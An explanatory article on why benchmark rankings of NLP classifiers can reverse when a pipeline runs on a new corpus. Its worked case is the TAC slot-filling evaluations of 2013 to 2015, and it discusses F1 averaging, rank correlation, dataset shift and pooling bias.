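# Why benchmark rankings can reverse when a system runs on a different corpus

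## Component benchmarks, pipelines and what a ranking reversal is

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples on which developers score and rank models. They score every model by the same rule and often use the ranking to choose a model for a larger system. The system then runs on its own body of text, the deployment corpus, which may come from different sources than the benchmark did. Sometimes model A scores above model B on the benchmark but below it on the deployment corpus, which is called a ranking reversal. A developer who chose A over B because of the benchmark has then installed the model that performs worse on the deployment corpus.

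Reversals are especially easy to miss when the model is only one part of a system. A pipeline is a system of stages, each working on the output of the one before, and a component is one of those stages. One well-documented case comes from slot filling, a task in which a program searches a large text collection for missing facts about a named entity.

### One question through a pipeline

The Text Analysis Conference (TAC) ran slot filling as a yearly competition. Given a query such as "Who founded Apple?", a system had to return names, each with a sentence from the collection that supports it. The system that Adel and Schütze (2019) describe in *Type-aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Slot Filling* handles such a query roughly like this:

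1. Document retrieval: the system adds other names for the company, such as "Apple Inc", searches for documents that mention any of them, and keeps at most 300.
2. Entity matching: it links each mention of "Apple" to a Wikipedia entry and drops documents about some other Apple. It keeps the 100 most relevant of the rest.
3. Candidate extraction: it splits the documents into sentences and finds those that refer to Apple, including ones that only say "the company". From these it picks out names of a suitable type, such as people's names.
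4. Relation classification: for each candidate, a classifier decides whether the sentence states the relation in question. "Steve Jobs started Apple" does. "Steve Jobs praised Apple" does not.

The last step discards answers whose classifier score falls below a threshold. The developers choose a threshold for each relation using development data, which are labelled examples that they keep separate from the test data.

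Pink, Nothman and Curran (2014), in *Analysing recall loss in named entity slot filling*, treat each stage of a pipeline as a filter over the correct answers. Later stages can reject wrong candidates but cannot recover a correct answer that an earlier stage never produced.

### Why developers score the classifier alone

The TAC organizers scored only the final output of whole systems, and human annotators judged the answers. A team that later improved its classifier could not easily get comparable judgements for the new output. Running the whole system is also slow. Adel and Schütze report that one step, coreference resolution (working out what "he" or "the company" refers to), took several months on the full TAC collection of about two million documents.

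Adel, Roth and Schütze (2016), in *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models for Slot Filling*, therefore built a benchmark for the classifier. They took answers that annotators had already judged in the 2012 to 2014 competitions, extracted the supporting sentences, and labelled each sentence as stating the relation or not, which gave 39,386 examples. Anyone can run a new classifier on these examples without the rest of the pipeline and get the same score every time. The team expected that tuning a model on this benchmark would also improve the full system, and checked this against full-system results on the 2013 and 2014 queries.

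That expectation assumes that the benchmark sentences resemble those the classifier will receive from the earlier stages, and that the same errors lower both the benchmark score and the score of the final output. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, describes the same trade-off in current systems. Scoring components separately shows where a fault lies but can miss faults in how the components fit together. Scoring the final answer can reveal those faults but doesn't show where they lie, so the guide recommends doing both.

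In *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in which the better module is part of the lower-scoring system. Two modules write reports from retrieved papers. If a fraction *e* of the required papers reaches them, module A scores 0.8*e* and module B scores 0.5*e*, so A is better on any shared input. But A's search stage finds 20% of the required papers and B's finds 40%, so A's full system scores 0.16 and B's scores 0.20. Testing on more tasks would only confirm the 0.04 gap, because it comes from the difference in search rather than from chance.

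A team that swaps classifiers inside a single pipeline avoids this problem, because every classifier gets its input from the same earlier stages. That input may still differ from the benchmark's.

### Precision, recall and two averages

Precision (*P*) is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Recall (*R*) is the share of the correct answers that the system found. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either one is low. Adel and Schütze found that only 59.64% of the correct answers to first-step queries in the 2015 competition reached their classifier. Even with a perfect classifier, precision would be 1 and recall 0.5964, so the whole system's F1 could not exceed 2 × 0.5964/1.5964, or about 0.75.

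When a system handles many relations, someone has to turn many results into one number. Micro F1 pools all the decisions and computes F1 once, so common relations dominate. Macro F1 computes F1 for each relation and takes the plain average, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. These can favour different models. Suppose that a test set holds 100 true job titles and 10 true founders:

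| | Job titles (right / wrong / missed) | Founders (right / wrong / missed) | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80 / 20 / 20, F1 0.80 | 2 / 8 / 8, F1 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 70 / 30 / 30, F1 0.70 | 8 / 2 / 2, F1 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Model A wins on micro F1 and model B wins easily on macro F1, with no change in the data at all.

The choice of average can also reverse the ranking of real models. Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Why only Micro-F1?*, compared two relation classifiers, BERT-EM and PTR, on the standard dataset SemEval-2010 Task 8. BERT-EM led on micro F1, 89.1 to 88.4, but trailed on macro F1, 82.7 to 87.8. Macro F1 is informative about rare relations, but it can be unstable when a class has few test examples. One class in this dataset has only one, which considerably affected the macro scores. A claim that two models changed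 order between a benchmark and a full system means little unless both rankings use the same average.

### A high correlation can hide the wrong winner

To check whether a benchmark predicts full-system results, researchers usually score several models on both and compute a correlation. Pearson's *r* measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. A rank correlation ignores the scores and compares only the two orders. Spearman's ρ uses the differences between each model's two ranks. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of models that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. All three run from −1 to 1. Kendall's τ is the most direct to interpret because, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2.

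Here are five invented models:

| | Benchmark F1 | Full-system F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 15 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 20 |
| Model 4 | 60 | 26 |
| Model 5 | 62 | 24 |

Pearson's *r* is 0.99, ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.8, so the benchmark looks excellent by all three measures. But it ranks model 5 first, and model 4 is the best one to install. Only one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order, yet that pair determines which model is chosen. If models 1 and 2 had swapped places instead, ρ and τ would have been the same, and the benchmark would have ranked the best model first.

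For this reason *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables, treats disagreement about first place as a separate question from τ. It bounds the chance that two independent benchmarks rank different models first, and the bound depends on the gap between the best model and the second best. When that gap is small, a high overall correlation gives little assurance that the benchmarks agree on the best model.

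A single terrible model can also produce most of Pearson's *r*. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) compared automatic scores for machine translation with human ratings. For English to German, the YiSi-2 score correlated with human ratings at 0.92 across 22 systems, but removing two outlying systems reduced the correlation to −0.01. For German to English, the BLEU score agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on the top four. Mathur and colleagues attribute such swings largely to the instability of *r* on a handful of systems of similar quality, so a correlation over four models is weak evidence in either direction.

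### Lower scores and changed orders

Suppose classifiers A and B score 60 and 55 on a benchmark. If they score 40 and 35 on the deployment corpus, the benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well they would work, but A is still the better classifier. If they score 40 and 45, B is better. Scores drop sharply in both cases, but only the second is a rank reversal.

Koyejo writes in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass", meaning that its scores can be poor measures of how good each model is but still rank the models correctly. A correct ranking is often enough for choosing between two models, but deciding whether a system is good enough to release requires accurate scores. Koyejo adds that the ranking can also be wrong, for instance when some developers have trained their models towards the test more than others have.

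The reliability of rankings seems to vary by field. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) argues that in image classification, rankings carried over between datasets while scores did not. He does not extend this claim to language model benchmarks that average many tasks, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

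Some rank reversals occur without a new corpus. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) define a rank reversal more broadly, as any case where the estimated order of two models differs from their true order on the measure of interest. In one of their examples, a linear model and a decision tree predict Californian house prices from samples of 2,000 districts. The tree is far better, with a typical error of about $74,000 against $200,000. But cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the sample for testing, chose the linear model about 75% of the time, even though its error estimates were nearly right on average. Before attributing a reversal to the deployment corpus, evaluators should therefore check whether the benchmark could reliably order the models on its own kind of data.

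### Three ways the data can change

Domain mismatch is the general name for a difference between the text that developers used to build or test a model and the text that it meets in use. A common cause is a change in source mix, the shares of a corpus that come from news, web pages, discussion forums and so on. Statisticians divide such changes by what exactly moves. Write *X* for the input (here, a sentence with a candidate name) and *Y* for its correct label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives compact definitions of three types:

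- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the relation between input and label, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. Forum users write "woz and jobs started apple in a garage lol" where a newspaper would write "Apple, founded by Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak". Both sentences state the founders, as they always did.
- Label shift: the labels change in frequency, but the inputs within each label, P(*X*|*Y*), look as before. Perhaps one candidate sentence in five used to state a founder, and now one in twenty does.
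- Concept drift: the correct label for the same input changes. New guidelines might tell annotators to stop counting an early investor as a founder.

Covariate shift and label shift are harder to tell apart than they look, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) also points out. Suppose the word "started" occurs in 60% of the candidate sentences that state a founder and in 10% of those that do not. When one candidate in five states a founder, a sentence with "started" does so 60% of the time (0.12 out of 0.20). When one in twenty does, the figure falls to 24% (0.03 out of 0.125). The meaning of "started" is the same in both cases, but a classifier that relies on the word and accepts anything above even odds is right to accept these sentences in the first case and wrong to accept them in the second.

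Switching from a news corpus to forum posts can involve all of these changes at once. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, found that the vast majority of studies consider one of them, covariate shift. It also found that a growing share of studies claim to test generalisation without examining how their test data relate to the training data.

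### Carrying a ranking to a new corpus

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use validity theory to examine what would justify applying a benchmark ranking to a different corpus. Psychologists developed this theory to decide what one may conclude from a test score. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that each assumption needs its own evidence.

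The most modest conclusion to draw from a benchmark is generalization, meaning that a model's score or rank on the benchmark's examples also holds for new examples from the same source. This conclusion is justified if the test examples are a large random sample from that source and are independent of the model. Even so, it can fail for rankings. In a 2017 challenge to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, resampling the test data changed the top-ranked model for school grades more than half the time.

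Extrapolation is the step from one benchmark to other datasets, and more test examples from the old source don't support it. It requires evidence that performance holds up across the relevant kinds of data and that results under one metric are informative about results under others. Freiesleben and Zezulka think this evidence is often better for rankings than for scores, and they advise researchers to limit their claims to what the evidence supports. The 2012 to 2014 benchmark could support a claim about how the slot-filling classifiers perform on similar sentences, but a claim about forum posts would need results on forum posts.

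A pipeline adds another inference, from the classifier to the full system. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why it is risky to support each inference separately. Two inferences can each be sound and still not combine, because the first may end with a different population, system or outcome from the one the second starts with. Adel and colleagues had good evidence that better classifiers on their benchmark made better full systems, but it came from the 2013 and 2014 queries, and the TAC organizers changed the collection in 2015. Showing separately that the classifiers keep their order on forum sentences would not establish that the better ones still make better full systems on the new collection, since the evidence for that link would still come from the older one.

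## The slot-filling evaluations of 2013 to 2015

In 2016, scores on the slot-filling benchmark closely tracked the results of the full pipeline. Three years later, Adel and Schütze published results for a newer set of classifiers on the 2015 competition data, and these ranked differently in the pipeline than on the benchmark. They attributed the difference to the discussion-forum text that made up most of the 2015 corpus. They may be right, but the questions, the classifiers and the rule for accepting an answer had changed too, and their published figures suggest that part of the new order comes from the way the scorer pools two kinds of question.

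### Building the benchmark from judged answers

Annotators marked 59,755 answers from the 2012 to 2014 competitions as either completely correct or completely wrong. Adel and colleagues kept an answer only if their script could find both the queried entity and the proposed answer in its supporting sentence. Many of the published sentence positions were incorrect, and the filter removed about a third of the answers, leaving the benchmark's 39,386 examples. Roughly one in five of these states the relation in question. The team used the examples from 2012 and 2013 as development data and tested on those from 2014.

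This method produces clean labels with little effort, but the examples are unusual because every sentence in the benchmark is one that a competing system had already returned as an answer. In a running pipeline, the classifier also receives all the candidates that no system would have returned, and Adel (2018), in *Deep Learning Methods for Knowledge Base Population*, notes that very many candidates there are wrong. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of true candidates and 5% of wrong ones. If one candidate in five is true, 75% of the answers it accepts are correct. If only one in fifty is true, about 20% are correct. Accepting doubtful candidates can therefore reduce precision slightly on the benchmark but sharply in the pipeline, even when both use the same kind of text.

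### The correlations of 2016

The 2016 comparison involved three kinds of classifier. The first matches fixed phrases, such as "founder of", between the two names. The second, a support vector machine (SVM), learns a weight for each word and short phrase in the sentence. The third, a convolutional neural network (CNN), represents words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers, so it can recognise "established by" after training on "founded by". On the 2014 examples, the phrase matcher had a macro F1 of 0.36, the SVM 0.48 and the CNN 0.46. A weighted combination of all three reached 0.53.

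Adel and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline with each classifier alone and with every combination of them. Pearson's *r* between the benchmark score and the pipeline's F1 was 0.89 on the 2013 queries and 0.82 on the 2014 queries. They concluded that good results on the benchmark lead to good results in the full system.

Several features of this comparison made a high correlation likely. The combinations share components, so the data points are not independent. The classifiers also differed widely in quality, and a benchmark can more easily separate 0.36 from 0.53 than 0.46 from 0.48. For the 2014 figure, the benchmark used sentences that systems had returned for the 2014 queries, and the pipeline ran on those same queries. The 2013 figure compares scores across two years' queries, but the team had tuned its classifiers on examples from 2013. Neither figure shows how well the benchmark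 would predict results on new queries, even on the same corpus.

### The corpus changes

From 2009 to 2014 the competition used one large collection. For 2015 the organizers required documents that no participant had seen. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which prepares the competition's data, took them from two news agencies' archives and from a pool of over a million forum threads. Adel and Schütze give these counts:

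| | Until 2014 | Share | 2015 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 1,000,257 | 47.65% | 8,938 | 18.19% |
| Web pages | 999,999 | 47.63% | 0 | 0% |
| Discussion forums | 99,063 | 4.72% | 40,186 | 81.81% |
| Total | 2,099,319 | | 49,124 | |

The earlier forum share is reported as 4.19%, but the reported counts give 4.72%. On either figure, forums grew from under 5% of the collection to more than four fifths of it, and the later collection contained no web pages.

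Participants had no labelled examples from the 2015 corpus to prepare with. *TAC KBP 2015 Data*, from TAC's organizer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers teams the data of past competitions for development. It dates the 2015 corpus to August of that year and the annotators' judgements to November, after the systems had run. Teams therefore set their thresholds, combination weights and model settings using older labelled data.

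The document counts probably overstate how much the classifiers' input changed, though. *Overview of Linguistic Resources for the TAC KBP 2015 Evaluations*, by Ellis, Getman and colleagues at the consortium, breaks down the 30,654 answers that annotators had judged by the time it was written. Only 14,706 of them, or 48%, came from forum text. Annotators accepted 23.5% of these and 29.7% of the answers from news, so forums supplied about 42% of the correct answers. In the benchmark's 2014 examples, 26.6% came from web pages or forums. Measured by answers, then, the share from outside the news rose from about a quarter to about a half, which is still a large shift but much smaller than the rise from 5% to 82% in the document counts.

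In the old collection, too, the mix of sources differs between documents and answers. More than half of the documents were web pages or forum threads, but these supplied only 12.5% of the benchmark examples from 2012 and 2013. Judged answers are also an imperfect guide to the source mix the classifiers received, because they leave out the candidates that the classifiers rejected. Determining that mix would require counting all the candidates that entered the classifiers.

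### Five classifiers in a new order

The classifiers of 2016 were binary: the team trained one model per relation, and each model answers yes or no. For the 2019 article, Adel and Schütze also trained multi-class networks. A multi-class network is a single model that chooses between 22 relations and "none of these". A binary model for dates of birth only ever receives a person and a date, whereas the multi-class network receives pairs of every type. They therefore tried three ways of adding information about types:

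- Pipeline types: the network receives the types that the relation calls for, such as a person and an organization for employment.
- Joint training: the network learns to predict the two types from the sentence while it learns to predict the relation.
- Structured prediction: the network scores the first type, the relation and the second type as one sequence, so it can learn which combinations go together.

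The table compares the five CNNs' scores on the 2014 benchmark examples with the 2015 pipeline results. All scores are F1 times 100. The benchmark's micro scores come from Adel, and the other scores come from Adel and Schütze, whose system numbers are in brackets.

| CNN | Benchmark macro | Benchmark micro | Pipeline macro | Pipeline micro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary (II) | 45 | 43 | 24.92 | 21.39 |
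| Multi-class (V) | 40 | 22 | 23.86 | 21.76 |
| With pipeline types (VI) | 38 | 28 | 21.51 | 18.92 |
| With joint training (VII) | 38 | 22 | 24.20 | 22.17 |
| With structured prediction (VIII) | 41 | 23 | 25.12 | 22.08 |

The binary CNN leads the benchmark by four points of macro F1 but ranks fourth of five in the pipeline on micro F1. The jointly trained network ranks first in the pipeline, although it tied for last on benchmark macro F1. A developer who chose the binary CNN for its benchmark score would have got 0.78 points less pipeline micro F1 than with the jointly trained network.

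Adel and Schütze acknowledge that this seems to contradict the correlations of 2016. They write, "We assume that the reason is domain mismatch", and point to the change in the corpus. They did not run an experiment to test this assumption.

### Macro rankings mostly held and micro rankings did not

Adel and Schütze print only macro F1 for the benchmark but both averages for the pipeline. How far the two orders disagree depends on which columns one compares:

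| Benchmark score | Pipeline score | Spearman's ρ | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macro | Micro | −0.10 | 4 | 5 |
| Macro | Macro | 0.72 | 7 | 2 |
| Micro | Micro | −0.72 | 2 | 7 |

(Each row leaves out one pair that is tied on the benchmark.)

When both the benchmark and the slot-filling evaluation are scored by micro F1, they rank the classifiers in nearly opposite orders. A change of measure therefore can't be the main explanation for the reversal, though it could seem to be from the article alone, which lacks the benchmark's micro scores reported in Adel's thesis. The macro rankings agree fairly well, so the benchmark predicted the order of the classifiers when every relation counted equally, but not when common relations dominated.

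The 2016 correlations also seem to have mixed macro and micro averages, since Adel and colleagues averaged the benchmark scores over relations and micro F1 was the competition's only official measure until 2014. The closest counterpart for the newer classifiers is Pearson's *r* between benchmark macro F1 and pipeline micro F1, which is 0.28. Mixing averages didn't prevent a high correlation in 2016, so it can't fully explain the later low one.

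None of these coefficients is strong evidence, because there are only five classifiers. If the pipeline had ranked them at random, ρ would still have been 0.72 or higher about one time in twelve, and −0.72 or lower equally often. The classifiers' scores were also closer together than those in 2016. On the 2012 and 2013 examples, the four multi-class networks had macro scores of 52 or 53, so the benchmark did not clearly rank them against each other, only below the binary CNN.

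### Two kinds of question in one score

In the earlier slot-filling competitions, each query paired one entity with one relation. In 2015, 930 of the 1,951 judged queries had a second step. After "Who founded Apple?" the system might have to give each founder's date of birth, and the second answer counted as correct only if the first was too. The pipeline scores in the table above pool both steps.

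This pooling matters a great deal for the binary and jointly trained systems. Adel and Schütze report precision and recall for each step, and they mention that the jointly trained system found 398 correct answers in total. From these figures one can work back to the underlying counts:

| | First step: returned / correct | F1 | Second step: returned / correct | F1 | Pooled F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
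| Binary (II) | 1,126 / 358 | 29.91 | 643 / 63 | 8.17 | 21.39 |
| Joint training (VII) | 1,089 / 353 | 29.95 | 334 / 45 | 7.29 | 22.17 |

The two systems are practically equal on the first step, and the binary system is better on the second. Yet the jointly trained system is 0.78 points ahead when the scorer pools the steps.

The reason is how F1 treats extra answers. If a system returns *n* answers, *c* of them correct, and there are *g* correct answers to find, then F1 is 2*c*/(*n* + *g*). Extra answers raise F1 only if the share of them that is correct exceeds half the current F1. On the second step, the binary system returned 309 more answers than the jointly trained system and had 18 more correct ones, a share of 5.8%. The jointly trained system's second-step F1 is 7.29, so the threshold is 3.6% and the extra answers raise the score. The same answers lower the pooled score, because the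 jointly trained system's pooled F1 is 22.17 and the threshold is therefore 11.1%.

The binary system would have scored higher without the second step, with a pooled F1 of 21.74 instead of 21.39. If both systems had skipped that step, the binary one would have been ahead, 21.74 to 21.68. So the reversal between these two depends on how many doubtful second-step answers each one accepted. The pipeline raised every acceptance threshold by 0.1 for the second step, regardless of classifier, which may have suited some classifiers better than others.

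First-step questions are also the fairer comparison with 2013 and 2014. On these alone, ρ between benchmark macro F1 and pipeline micro F1 rises from −0.10 to 0.31, and ρ between benchmark macro F1 and pipeline macro F1 rises from 0.72 to 0.82. The top four systems have micro F1 scores between 29.91 and 30.25. The binary CNN is the lowest of the four, but replacing five of its wrong answers with correct ones would have put it first. The change to explain on first-step questions is therefore mostly the loss of its large benchmark lead, since there is hardly any evidence that it became worse than the others.

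### Thresholds, partners and repeated facts

A year before the article, Adel's thesis discussed some of the same pipeline results without using the corpus to explain them. It suggests that the acceptance threshold may be an important setting for multi-class networks. On the benchmark, a multi-class network gets credit for a relation only if it gives that relation the highest probability, but in the pipeline its score only has to pass the threshold for that relation.

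Suppose the network gives "founder" a probability of 0.40 and "top employee" 0.45 for a sentence that mentions both roles. The benchmark counts this as a failure to recognise the founder, but a pipeline with a threshold of 0.35 accepts the answer. Adel found that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.55 worked better for the multi-class models than the higher ones used for binary models. The benchmark may therefore have understated how useful these networks would be with tuned thresholds.

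The micro and macro F1 scores also fit this account. On the benchmark, the plain multi-class CNN has a micro F1 of 22 and a macro F1 of 40. Adel takes such a gap as a sign that a model handles rare relations better than common ones. In the pipeline, the multi-class system does relatively well on micro F1 and worse on macro F1, and Adel infers that it has trouble with some rare relations. The weakness seems to have moved from common relations to rare ones. New text could cause this shift, but so could a separate threshold for each relation. Tuning the thresholds on the benchmark's development examples and scoring the test examples again would help distinguish these explanations without running the pipeline.

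The systems also differed in their SVMs. Each system added the CNN's score to those of a phrase matcher and an SVM, and Adel and Schütze paired the binary CNN with binary SVMs and the multi-class CNNs with a multi-class SVM. The multi-class SVM was much weaker, with a macro F1 of 37 on the benchmark against 48 for the binary SVMs, and a micro F1 of 11.49 against 19.27 in a pipeline without any CNN. The SVM is therefore unlikely to explain the success of the multi-class systems, and may have hidden how good their CNNs were. Still, the benchmark columns give scores for a CNN alone and the pipeline columns give scores for a mixture, whereas the 2016 study compared each mixture with its own benchmark score.

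The SVM results are also evidence that the benchmark still worked. The binary SVMs ranked far above the multi-class one both on the benchmark and in the pipeline on the 2015 corpus. The forum text may have had other effects, but it did not erase a difference that large.

Another mismatch is that the benchmark counts sentences, while the pipeline counts distinct answers. If ten sentences in the corpus say that Steve Jobs founded Apple, a classifier that accepts nine of them scores far higher on the benchmark than one that accepts three, but both give the pipeline the same answer. Wrongly accepted sentences are less likely to repeat each other, so each one can add a new wrong answer. The pipeline score thus tends to favor precision over recall more than the benchmark does. Three of the four multi-class systems did have higher precision and lower recall than the binary one.

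In *When ACE met KBP*, Min, Freedman and colleagues describe a broader pattern in which, in their experience, improving the extraction components does not produce better knowledge bases. They suspect a similar cause, which is that sentence-level tests give credit for finding the same fact again. This explanation would apply to a corpus of any genre.

### Harder questions in 2015

The consortium also changed how it wrote the queries. According to Ellis and colleagues, the 2015 queries had to overlap heavily in their entities and, wherever possible, use ambiguous names for them. Annotators wrote 1,327 queries with known answers. The consortium then generated 1,230 more by swapping in a different relation, and most likely many of these had no answer in the corpus. A system that readily returns doubtful answers would score poorly on such queries, whatever the source of the text.

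The way the consortium assembled the corpus may also have made the task harder. It started with the documents the questions were based on, then added documents containing names similar to those in the questions until the corpus had about 50,000 documents. A random sample of forum threads and news stories would have contained fewer of these similar names.

Human annotators also did worse in 2015. Each year the consortium's annotators search the documents themselves for a limited time, and annotators judge their answers as they would a system's. Their F1 was 62 in 2014. For 2015, Ellis and colleagues give 46 in their text and 30 in a table, without explaining the difference. They attribute the drop mainly to the new query requirements, which forced annotators to write many linked queries at once and left less attention for finding answers, and partly to the larger number of queries. They do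 not mention forum text as a cause. The drop is little evidence about the order of the classifiers, but it shows that 2015 differed from earlier years in ways unrelated to genre.

### Correct answers that nobody had judged

The newer classifiers can also be marked wrong for correct answers, a penalty called pooling bias. Nobody can read two million documents, or even 50,000, to list every correct answer. The organizers therefore pool the answers that competing systems return, add those that annotators find by searching, and have annotators judge the pool. Later users score their systems against these judgements, and the scorer counts an answer that is missing from the pool as wrong even if it is correct.

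Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population*. The pool contains three of the four correct answers. A new system returns three correct answers, including the one missing from the pool. Its true precision is 3/3 and its true recall is 3/4. Against the pool, both are scored as 2/3, and its F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.67 because the answer missing from the pool counts as wrong.

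They then measured the bias on the 2015 competition's first-step questions, using 70 submissions from 18 teams. For each team, they removed from the pool every answer that only this team had found, then rescored its systems as if it had never taken part. Across the top 40 systems, the median loss in macro F1 was 2.05 points under a lenient rule that ignores whether the supporting sentence is acceptable, and 15.51 points under the official rule, which also requires a correct sentence. Neighbouring systems in the ranking differed by at most 1.5 points, so even the smaller loss was enough to change a system's rank.

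The newer CNN systems face this problem because the team ran them after the competition. Adel says so and warns that their scores are only partly comparable with the official ones. Those systems probably lost less than the typical outsider in the simulation, since the pool included answers from the team's own official runs. The best official run that Adel lists had a pooled micro F1 of 20.13. The later binary system, with richer SVM features, reached 21.39. That would be surprising if it had lost close to 15 points.

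However, even a few correct answers missing from the pool could reverse the ranking. The scorer counted 1,348 of the binary system's answers as wrong. If 16 of them were correct but missing from the pool, and the jointly trained system had no such answers, the binary system would overtake it on pooled micro F1.

Pooling bias could instead have lowered the multi-class systems' scores. The team's official runs used binary models, so the pool should cover the answers of binary systems better than those of multi-class ones. If so, removing the bias would widen the multi-class systems' lead. Annotators have not judged the new answers, so it is unknown whether the bias affected the order of these five systems, or in which direction.

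Chaganty and colleagues suspect the same bias in the benchmark itself, which Adel and colleagues built entirely from earlier systems' answers. If all those systems missed a particular wording, the benchmark contains no sentence that uses it, so a classifier that recognises the wording gets no credit for doing so.

### The runs that would test the explanation

Running the five newer systems on the 2013 and 2014 queries, with the old collection, would help separate the effect of the models from the effect of the data. The 2016 correlations came from those queries but used different classifiers, while the 2015 results came from the new classifiers on different queries. Nobody has published results for the new classifiers on the old queries.

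The other option is to score the 2015 answers separately for news and forums. Every answer cites its source document, and Ellis and colleagues have already split the judged answers this way. Precision would be easy to compute for each source. Recall needs more care because a fact can appear in both kinds of text, but one could count only facts that annotators confirmed in just one of them. This comparison keeps the year, the question-writing rules and the classifiers fixed and varies only the source.

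The binary CNN's benchmark lead is the result to watch in both:

| On the 2013–14 queries | On 2015 news | On 2015 forum text | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary leads | Binary leads | Lead disappears | Forum text |
| Binary leads | Lead disappears | Lead disappears | The new questions, or how the corpus was assembled |
| No lead | No lead | No lead | The classifiers' thresholds, or the difference between sentences and answers |

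Domain mismatch predicts the result in the first row. The result in the third row would mean that the benchmark never predicted pipeline results for multi-class networks, and that the 2016 correlations held only for the kinds of classifier in that study. In either comparison, evaluators should pair each of the five CNNs with the same SVM and report the two question steps separately. They should also resample the queries many times and count how often the order changes, since only a few answers separate the leading systems. New judgements of answers outside the pool would address pooling bias.

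Much of the preparatory work for the first comparison is already done. Adel and Schütze released their system's code and the output of the slow coreference step for the old collection.

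## How a change in source mix reverses a ranking

Separate scores for news and forum text would let an evaluator calculate how much the new source mix could have changed the ranking. The arithmetic is simplest for accuracy, the share of a classifier's decisions that are right. F1 needs a different calculation, because one model can have a higher F1 than another on every source and still have a lower F1 overall.

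### The crossing share

Suppose that a share *w*ₛ of the examples comes from source *s*, and that a model decides a fraction *a*ₛ of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is the sum of share times accuracy over all sources:

accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

For two models A and B, write *d*ₛ for A's accuracy on source *s* minus B's. A's overall lead is then a sum of the same kind:

lead = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …

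If A is more accurate on every source, every *d*ₛ is positive and A leads under any mix. A change of mix alone can reverse the order only if A is better on some sources and B on others.

With two sources, one can find the exact mix at which the order changes. Say A leads by *u* on news and trails by *v* on forums, and forums supply a share *w* of the examples. A's overall lead is (1 − *w*)*u* − *wv*, which is zero when *w* = *u*/(*u* + *v*). Here is an invented example:

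| | News | Forums | 4.7% forum text | 37.5% forum text | 81.8% forum text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.786 | 0.688 | 0.555 |
| Model B | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.733 | 0.688 | 0.625 |

Model A leads by 0.06 on news and trails by 0.10 on forums. If those scores stay fixed, the two models tie when forum text makes up 0.06/0.16, or 37.5%, of the documents. Model A leads by about 0.05 when the forum share is 4.7%, as in the old slot-filling collection, and trails by about 0.07 when it is 81.8%, as in 2015.

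However, the formula requires shares of the examples that the classifier receives, not shares of documents. The share of judged answers from outside the news rises from about 27% to 48%. If all of that text behaved like forum text, A would go from leading by 1.7 points to trailing by 1.7 points. The order still reverses, but a small test set might not detect either gap.

The formula also shows how far a new mix can shift A's lead, which falls by the increase in forum share times (*u* + *v*). Raising the forum share from 4.7% to 81.8% can therefore eliminate a 5.2-point lead only if A's results relative to B differ by more than 6.8 points between news and forums. In the example, the difference is 16 points.

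A ranking can reverse after a move to forum text even if the system that falls behind has no special weakness on forums. Suppose A leads by 5 points on web pages and trails by 1 point on both news and forums. Web pages made up almost half of the documents in the old collection, so A leads by about 1.9 points overall. The 2015 collection had no web pages, so A trails by 1 point. An evaluator who saw only the two overall scores might blame the forums, but the ranking reversed because the new collection left out the web pages, where A was stronger.

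### Shortcuts that help on one source

A model is likely to lead another on the main source and trail it elsewhere when it relies more on a shortcut that works on the main source. For example, a relation classifier might learn that news writers put a job title directly before a name, as in "Apple chief executive Tim Cook". Relying on this pattern would raise its score on news but could lower it on forums.

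Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied the same situation with images. In one of their datasets, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so a model could often guess the animal from its surroundings. They trained 500 classifiers per dataset and compared their accuracy on two mixes of a majority and a minority group, one 90/10 and one 50/50. A model that gains one point on the majority and loses between one and nine points on the minority scores higher on the 90/10 mix but lower on the 50/50 mix.

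When the data contained a shortcut, models with higher accuracy on the majority consistently had lower accuracy on the minority over some ranges. Without a shortcut, models that did well overall tended to do well on the minority too, so a change in source mix is much less likely to reverse their ranking.

### F1 has no fixed weights

Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the F1 scores on each source. A source's weight is its share of *n* + *g*, where *n* is the number of answers the model returned and *g* is the number of correct answers to find. Because *n* depends on the model, two models run on the same corpus have different weights. *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions* (2014) lists F1's family among the measures whose value on a dataset is not a sum over its examples.

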